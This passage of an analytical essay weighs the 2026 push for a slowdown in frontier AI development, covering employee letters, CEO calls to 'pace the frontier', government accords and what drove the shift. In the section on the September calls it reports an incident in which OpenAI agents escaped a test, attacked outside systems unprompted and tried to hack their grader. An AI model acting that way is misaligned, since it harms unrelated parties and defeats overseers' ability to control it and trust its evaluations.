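Some thought a slowdown might never be necessary. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" and wanted governments to design it carefully in advance rather than in a crisis. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google feared pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.

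Others were already close to asking for a slowdown. David Clyde, who works on training at OpenAI, was afraid of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, saw "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down".

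Drake Thomas of Anthropic gave some of the bleakest odds, though he called them very approximate. He estimated a roughly 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, and another 30% chance of a future far below what a wiser civilisation could achieve. In comments quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he said he would use the extra time to learn how AI systems work inside, build up independent auditors and prepare for biological threats, among other things.

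Dean Ball, who had opposed the 2025 statement on superintelligence, signed this one as OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan. He also said most of the signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "much faster than even today's". Ball and Thomas signed the same request, although the slowdown Ball described could involve faster progress than ever before.

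Vie McCoy of OpenAI opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI company, feared that many plans for a pause would give too few people control of AI, and wanted time to design a better plan. Both could sign the letter because it committed them only to having the option to pause.

Robert O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer, wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he signed simply because he agreed with the statement. He rejected the suspicion that signers were trying to promote their products or keep out competitors. He thought a deal with China would be very difficult but worth attempting. He also thought Americans could trust Chinese labs more easily than the Chinese could trust American ones, because leading Chinese companies publish their models and everyone would notice if they stopped publishing. That would be only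 a partial check, since a company could keep publishing older models while secretly training a stronger one.

### Whether the letter builds support for a pause or replaces it

The letter may have attracted so many signers because it asked for so little. Mowshowitz admired how it said "pace" instead of "pause" and separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one. People who disagreed about how dangerous AI was could sign it, and so could people who thought it was too early to slow down.

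Nate Soares of MIRI was glad the statement existed but thought it far from candid. He objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security problems or the end of humanity. His own version would have said that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research gets out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with that wording on the merits, but thought the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures.

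If Mowshowitz is right about that, the letter is little evidence of support for a pause. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause". The Google DeepMind researcher had expected fewer than 50 lab employees to ask publicly for everyone to be stopped. That prediction could still be right, because the letter asked for something else.

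The letter could also replace a stronger demand. An employee who wants a slowdown now may feel that signing is enough, and a company can endorse the letter while training its next model. Employees put little pressure on their employers by asking for something they both want. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post thought open letters from employees worked when they pressured management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return. This letter was aimed at the US government, which the commenter did not expect to give up control over a key military technology. The commenter compared the signers to physicists who opposed nuclear weapons and had little political influence.

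There is better evidence that the letter made it easier for people to speak. Clyde, Thomas and others used it to say publicly, under their own names, that they were frightened or wanted a slowdown. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because he thought the letter would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once people at the labs in both China and the United States could see that the others also wanted to slow down. Chinese researchers can learn what their American counterparts think from a letter signed in the West, but Americans would need other evidence of what people in China think.

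The letter also gave politicians something to cite. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), Representative Josh Gottheimer backed the letter a week after it appeared and called for mandatory rules on AI. Another commenter on Mowshowitz's post, who sometimes talks to policymakers, said such public signals were very useful because they made it politically safer for officials to act.

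Signing therefore has little downside for someone who supports a global pause in principle, as long as they still say plainly that they support one. Thomas signed the compromise text and then explained publicly where his own view was stronger.

### Asking companies to keep their promises

On 10 August 2026 Senator Sanders used the letter to ask for more than its signers had. He wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking them to pause AI development. He described the employees' request as a call for "a pause button" and said the Senate would act if the companies did not.

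Sanders based his demand on the companies' own promises. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models, or hold back new ones, if its safety procedures could not keep up. In 2025 Meta said it would stop development if a model reached its critical risk threshold and the company could not reduce the danger. OpenAI promised that year to "halt further development" at its own critical threshold until it had strong safeguards. Sanders argued that AI had now reached that point, citing the Hugging Face incident and the first use of AI to create new viruses.

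All three promises depended on how dangerous the AI was, so no company could excuse itself by saying that its rivals had not stopped. But each company judged the danger for itself, and Anthropic had already replaced the promise that Sanders quoted. Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI had recently applied its critical threshold to a model called Astra, restricted access to it and added precautions, but that Altman still intended to push for Astra's release soon. OpenAI evidently thought it could keep its promise without the extended halt that Sanders wanted.

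When Senator Sanders's office later presented his Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act, it said that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to back up their words. That is too sweeping if it includes OpenAI, which had paused some of its training after the Hugging Face incident, unless "meaningful" requires a pause that lasts until outsiders can see that the danger has passed.

Sanders would have had a weaker case if the companies had promised to stop only when others did, because each could have replied that its rivals had not stopped. His letter also left out Google, so a company that required all its main rivals to stop could have refused even if the other two recipients had agreed. A conditional promise to pause is easier to make, but it also gives each company a respectable reason to keep going.

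### Whether one lab should stop first

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks the situation has become too dangerous for labs to wait for one another. In remarks from August 2026 that Mowshowitz quotes, he argued that it was no longer rational for anyone to work on making frontier AI more capable. He denied that the labs were in a prisoner's dilemma, saying that if one person or lab stops, others find it easier to stop too. He thought industry coordination would be much better than one lab stopping alone, and laws and treaties better still, but feared they might take years. He accepted that his conclusion depended on how dangerous the situation was.

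In Roussel and colleagues' model of two racing states, Irving's two claims hold at different levels of harm. The first, that stopping is the better choice whatever the rival does, holds only at the highest levels of harm. The second, that one side's stopping can persuade the other to stop, already holds when a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.

At that level, stopping first is worthwhile if the chance that the rival will follow is more than about one in nine. If both sides race, each can expect −0.33. A state that pauses alone gets −0.43, which is 0.10 worse than racing. If the rival follows, each can expect 0.50, which is 0.83 better.

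A lab's real odds are probably worse than the model's. A lab has several rivals, and any that didn't fear a catastrophe enough would keep racing whatever the lab did. The model also leaves out the staff and customers a lab could lose to its rivals by stopping. Favaro and Clark expected a lone pause to change little except which lab was ahead.

Mowshowitz still disagreed with Irving, but much less confidently than he had two weeks earlier. He thought that pausing alone might be becoming the better choice for a lab, and that it would make coordination far easier. He would not have helped OpenAI resume work on more capable models without much stronger assurances than it had given in public.

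Irving's argument also applies to individual employees. The Anthropic employee who would probably quit if large fractions of the staff at other labs felt the same way was waiting for those staff to act first. If Irving is right, the employee should not wait, because each person who leaves makes it easier for the next to leave.

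## Whether campaigning changed what was politically possible, 2023 to 2026

People who campaign for a pause and people who think campaigning is a mistake are both predicting how others will respond. By December 2026, observers could compare those predictions with more than three years of events.

### What each side expected to happen

Campaigners expected support to spread as each person who spoke up made it easier for the next. They expected politicians to become more willing to discuss a halt, and Elmore also expected a pause to become more popular as people got used to the idea.

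Sceptics' forecasts differed. Leicht expected moderate politicians to attack the idea of a pause, milder safety rules to lose support by association with it, and any halt that passed to apply only to the United States. In January 2026 Amodei saw no prospect of an enforceable agreement with authoritarian countries. Shulman expected political momentum to grow, but because of clearer evidence of danger rather than campaigning.

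Most of these forecasts are compatible. Support can spread without governments agreeing on anything, and both Shulman and the campaigners would expect support to surge after a serious accident. They differ more on details such as whether support grew before anything frightening happened, whether politicians who rejected a pause also abandoned milder rules, and whether the people who changed their minds had been listening to campaigners.

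### The calls of September 2026

In January 2026 Amodei called even a substantial slowdown untenable. But on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they make their models more capable, and said two things had convinced him.

One was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He thought this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI, and that companies should pursue it very carefully, if at all.

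The other was the Hugging Face incident in July. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and, without being asked to, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. In Amodei's account, they behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", with some sacrificing themselves so the group could succeed. They also tried to hack the grader scoring them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He said that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it.

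His plan has three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators, such as the testing group METR, work inside it with much the same access as employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei also said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

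Other company heads responded within hours. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, while Elon Musk's reply began "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Musk owns xAI, which builds frontier models, and he also sells Anthropic a lot of data-centre capacity. Demis Hassabis agreed too (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*).

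At least some of these men already held this view. Hassabis had favoured a slower pace at Davos in January, and in July, according to Axios, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow down with White House officials. The main change in September was that they spoke more plainly and that the others quickly followed the first. Campaigners predict roughly this pattern, but a chief executive went first, and agreeing with him committed the others to very little.

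The idea of a pause gained less support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He said that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits were great, and that he believed people could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

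He had moved further on regulation. In September he had offered one voluntary step and asked for coordination on the others. Two months later he outlined a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, so it had started to keep its September promise.

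### A campaign with a mass audience

PauseAI's largest protest drew 300 people. The YouTube creators who lead Team Human, a campaign for a global slowdown, have more than 300 million subscribers combined, including 83 million for Mark Rober and about 26 million for the science channel Kurzgesagt. Many people subscribe to several of these channels, so the number of individual subscribers is smaller, and they have not necessarily signed anything.

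Supporters sign a two-sentence statement that calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements", according to Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, promises to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The campaign wants governments to track specialised AI chips, and the United States, China and other major nations to slow down together under a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency. It also endorses the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence, so its supporters are backing something close to a pause, though the statement they sign calls for a slowdown.

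The creators' reasons for joining vary as much as those of the people who signed the 2023 letter. One cited the Hugging Face incident. Lindsay Nikole mentioned the environment and the loss of critical thinking, and Jenny Hoyos mentioned misinformation. Leicht expected a coalition like this to lose interest in a treaty and give it up once legislators started bargaining. Team Human has not yet reached that point, and so far it has kept international agreements in the one statement that everybody signs.

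The campaign is poor evidence that public pressure changed the companies' positions. Its website cites the employees' letter in July and the chief executives' calls in September as reasons to join, so its current appeal relies on a shift that had already happened.

### What the polls can show

Team Human also says that 68% of voters back a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, citing a September 2026 poll by the progressive polling firm Data for Progress. This suggests that politicians who support a slowdown have little to fear from voters. But the figure combines two policies, and someone can want a ban on superintelligence without wanting to pause today's models.

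A single poll also cannot show whether opinion has changed. Elmore became a campaigner in 2023 partly because polls already showed strong support for regulating AI, so much of the public may have favoured restrictions from the start. To measure a change, pollsters would have to ask the same question of similar samples at different times. Even then, with 1,000 respondents per poll and support near 68%, a difference of less than about four percentage points could plausibly be due to chance.

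The timing of any rise in support would also matter. The Hugging Face incident could not explain a steady rise from 2023 to June 2026, but campaigning would be a less likely cause if support was flat until June and jumped in August. Comparing only 2023 with September 2026 would not distinguish these cases.

### The response from the White House

The day after Amodei's essay appeared, reporters in Ireland asked President Trump about it. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins with AI wins". *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he allowed that "we can put guardrails" but complained of "negative forces" raising "things that won't happen". The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quotes the phrase as "very negative forces". CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from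 tech leaders* (2026) quotes him as saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT".

This counts against the hope that politicians would listen once the experts asked plainly. Some campaigners had said governments weren't acting because no lab was begging the world to stop everyone. The companies' request was milder, but they build most of America's frontier models, and the president still dismissed it within a day.

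It is weaker evidence of a backlash. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, well before these calls, so they did not turn him against regulation. On 29 September, sixteen days after his remarks in Ireland, he brokered the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page accord calls for four layers of checks on AI companies, including independent board-level oversight and outside evaluators. In brokering it, Trump endorsed a version of Amodei's first step.

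The accord better fits another of the sceptics' fears, that politics would turn a strong demand into something else. Trump called it "morally binding", but Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules. Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. A politician who wants to do nothing more can cite the accord as proof that the problem is being dealt with. Leicht had worried about a harmful halt in one country, but the accord did not halt AI development in any country.

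### New models in November

Two of the companies whose heads had asked for a slowdown released stronger models within about two months. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave it a record 174 on an index that combines many tests of ability, compared with 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This increase was faster than the earlier trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2 later that month.

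Neither release was a broken promise, because Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast and that pacing did not mean a halt. Companies may also have done much of the work on these models before September, so the models of 2027 will be a better test of whether companies are slowing the growth of AI's abilities. If they were already slowing it, the scores should eventually fall below the old trend, but in November they were above it.

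There were a few real delays. According to Berkowitz, OpenAI said in August that it would slow development of Astra because of cybersecurity concerns. That was one company's decision about one model, and a newer version was out by November.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The United States and China came closest to the kind of agreement a global pause would need. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced on 25 September that the two countries would hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and open a channel for communicating about serious incidents. But it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

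The September deal falls short of the second of six stages in MIRI's path to a treaty. That stage combines such a channel with notice of large training runs, and negotiations over limits on AI come only after it.

The two presidents met again in November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to address its security risks together and keep it under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans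 in charge of military AI*, 2026).

In Shenzhen, the American president, not Xi, rejected global rules. That is some evidence against the claim, often made by opponents of a pause, that China would never cooperate. But Xi's words committed China to little. A country that is behind gains whenever the leading country slows down, so its government has reason to call for caution whether or not it would stop its own companies.

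| Date in 2026 | Parties | What they agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September | United States and China | Talks on AI and a channel for incidents | Which incidents count and what each side must disclose |
| 29 September | The White House and six AI companies | Internal controls, outside evaluators and board oversight | Legal force |
| 9 November | Six countries and ten companies, in the Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Deadlines and common limits on risk |
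| By 20 November | Trump and Xi, according to Bessent | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | How it would work |

None of these agreements requires anyone to slow down. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) lists France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the signatories of the Paris Call. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so even a strict version would not have covered the two countries that matter most to a pause.

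At the United Nations, a framework for managing AI risks was still only a proposal. At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to create one within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to evaluate and verify its risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Such methods could later help countries verify a pause, but Guterres did not ask for one.

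The Barbados summit also showed why a worldwide limit on computing power would be hard to negotiate. Participants urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control, but they also wanted regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries basic access to computing. A treaty could allow both, since MIRI's draft would not restrict small training runs. Negotiators would still have to persuade governments that want more chips to accept inspections and a limit on how many they could use together.

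### Events as the cause

On the record up to December, influential people had become more willing to ask for an agreement to slow down, as the campaigners expected, but the sceptics were right that no agreement would follow. It is harder to tell whether campaigning contributed to that willingness.

Amodei did not credit campaigners in his own explanation. He cited AI's faster progress and the Hugging Face incident, and thought that slowing AI in 2023 "made little sense". He may not know everything that influenced him, and may prefer not to credit protesters, but his explanation fits much of the timing. In July, Axios also attributed the momentum for a slowdown to that summer's leaps in AI's abilities.

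The incident cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had already said in June that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The automation of AI research better explains that statement, which appeared in an essay on the subject. The incident may then have helped turn support for having the option into a call to use it.

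The effects of automation and the incident are also hard to separate, because both happened in the same few months and both made it easier to believe that companies could lose control of their systems. If Amodei had written his essay in early July, before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the incident, automation would have been enough to prompt it. Drafts could show whether he was already planning the essay then.

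### Commercial motives

The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case to "stop open source" and concentrate economic power in Anthropic. A slowdown can help companies that are already ahead, because they can more easily afford to comply with new rules and rivals have less chance to overtake them. According to Stanciuc, Amodei also wanted Washington to waive antitrust law so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Regulators normally forbid competitors to agree on how fast to improve their products, because such agreements may harm customers.

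The sums involved make the suspicion reasonable. According to Basu, a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's public share sale included a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and a warning to investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Altman said OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could make confident decisions about safety.

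Some of the disagreement within the industry matches commercial interests. The heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips, so a slowdown would hurt it directly. Musk's support is harder to explain this way, because xAI would gain from a chance to catch up, but he also earns money from Anthropic.

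But Anthropic already wanted to stay ahead in January, when Amodei was calling a slowdown untenable, so that motive cannot explain why he changed his position in September unless the coming share sale or pressure from rivals strengthened it. It may better explain which rules he asked for than why he asked for any.

The companies' response to rules that hurt them would be better evidence of their motives than their statements. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. If Anthropic still supports such a law after a regulator blocks one of its own models, a purely commercial explanation will look weak. Palihapitiya's explanation will look stronger if Anthropic supports only limits on open models and on chip sales to China.

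### What campaigners and insiders can claim

In 2026, protesters asked the heads of AI companies to promise to stop if others did, and some organisers credit the protests with prompting the companies' statements. The statements did come after protests, but this is weak evidence, because protests had been held since 2023 and a statement at almost any time would have come after one.

The case that people inside the companies made a difference is better documented. Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the employees' July letter, which he had signed and which his essay links to. A few days before the essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Berkowitz credited this resignation with bringing the safety debate to the wider public that week and described a surge of outrage in Congress,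 but thought the essay was not necessarily a direct response to it.

Coxon influenced people by leaving publicly. Private warnings were less effective in the one case that became public. On the day of the White House accord, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Private persuasion may sometimes work, since outsiders rarely hear about the warnings a company heeds. But people who stay silent in public to protect their influence inside a company should want evidence that they have that influence.

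Campaigning and events may also have worked together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of company heads calling for a slowdown in 2026 depended on both:

| | No security breach | Security breach |
|---|---|---|
| No campaign since 2023 | 5% | 40% |
| Campaign since 2023 | 10% | 60% |

The campaign adds 5 percentage points without a breach and 20 with one. Its effect is larger after a breach because people who have already heard the argument for slowing down know what to ask for when something goes wrong. Someone judging the campaign in June 2026 would have seen almost no effect, although most of its value was still to come. The breach matters more than the campaign, adding 35 points without the campaign and 50 with it.

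The rise from 5% to 60% is 55 points. The campaign alone accounts for 5 of them and the breach alone for 35. The remaining 15 appear only when both happen, so they can't be credited to either one alone. With different numbers, the campaign could add nothing, or could weaken the breach's effect by making a slowdown look like a partisan demand. The events of 2026 happened only once, so they can't show which numbers are right.

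Researchers could still learn about the effect of campaigning by comparing people who had heard from campaigners with people who had not. ControlAI has briefed more than 90 congressional offices. If the offices it reached before July responded more strongly to the breach than similar offices it had not reached, its work probably mattered. For example, support for a slowdown might rise from 10% to 40% among the briefed offices and from 5% to 20% among the others. The 15-point difference between those rises would be a rough estimate of the briefings' effect. The estimate could be too high, because offices that agree to a meeting may already be more worried about AI. ControlAI could avoid this problem in future by choosing at random which of several willing offices to brief first.

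Records from inside the companies would also help show whether campaigning or events did more to shape the executives' statements. The evidence for campaigners' influence would be stronger if executives discussed protests, polls or calls from worried legislators while drafting those statements, and weaker if they discussed only test results and the breach.

On current evidence, events probably did the most to change what company heads were willing to say. Employees who spoke publicly probably had the next largest effect, since they supplied the wording and drew much of the attention. There is little direct evidence that the early protests had an effect. They could have prepared people to respond as they did, but nobody has measured that.

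This does not settle who was right in 2023. Amodei argues that a slowdown then would have been useless because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful AI. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, Shulman was sensible to save a pause for later. But a campaign that began in 2023 could have led to a later pause. Manheim had warned that a treaty would take years to negotiate, and in September 2026 Amodei was asking for global coordination that still lacked a reliable way to verify it. Governments would have made more progress on verification by then if they had started work on it three years earlier.
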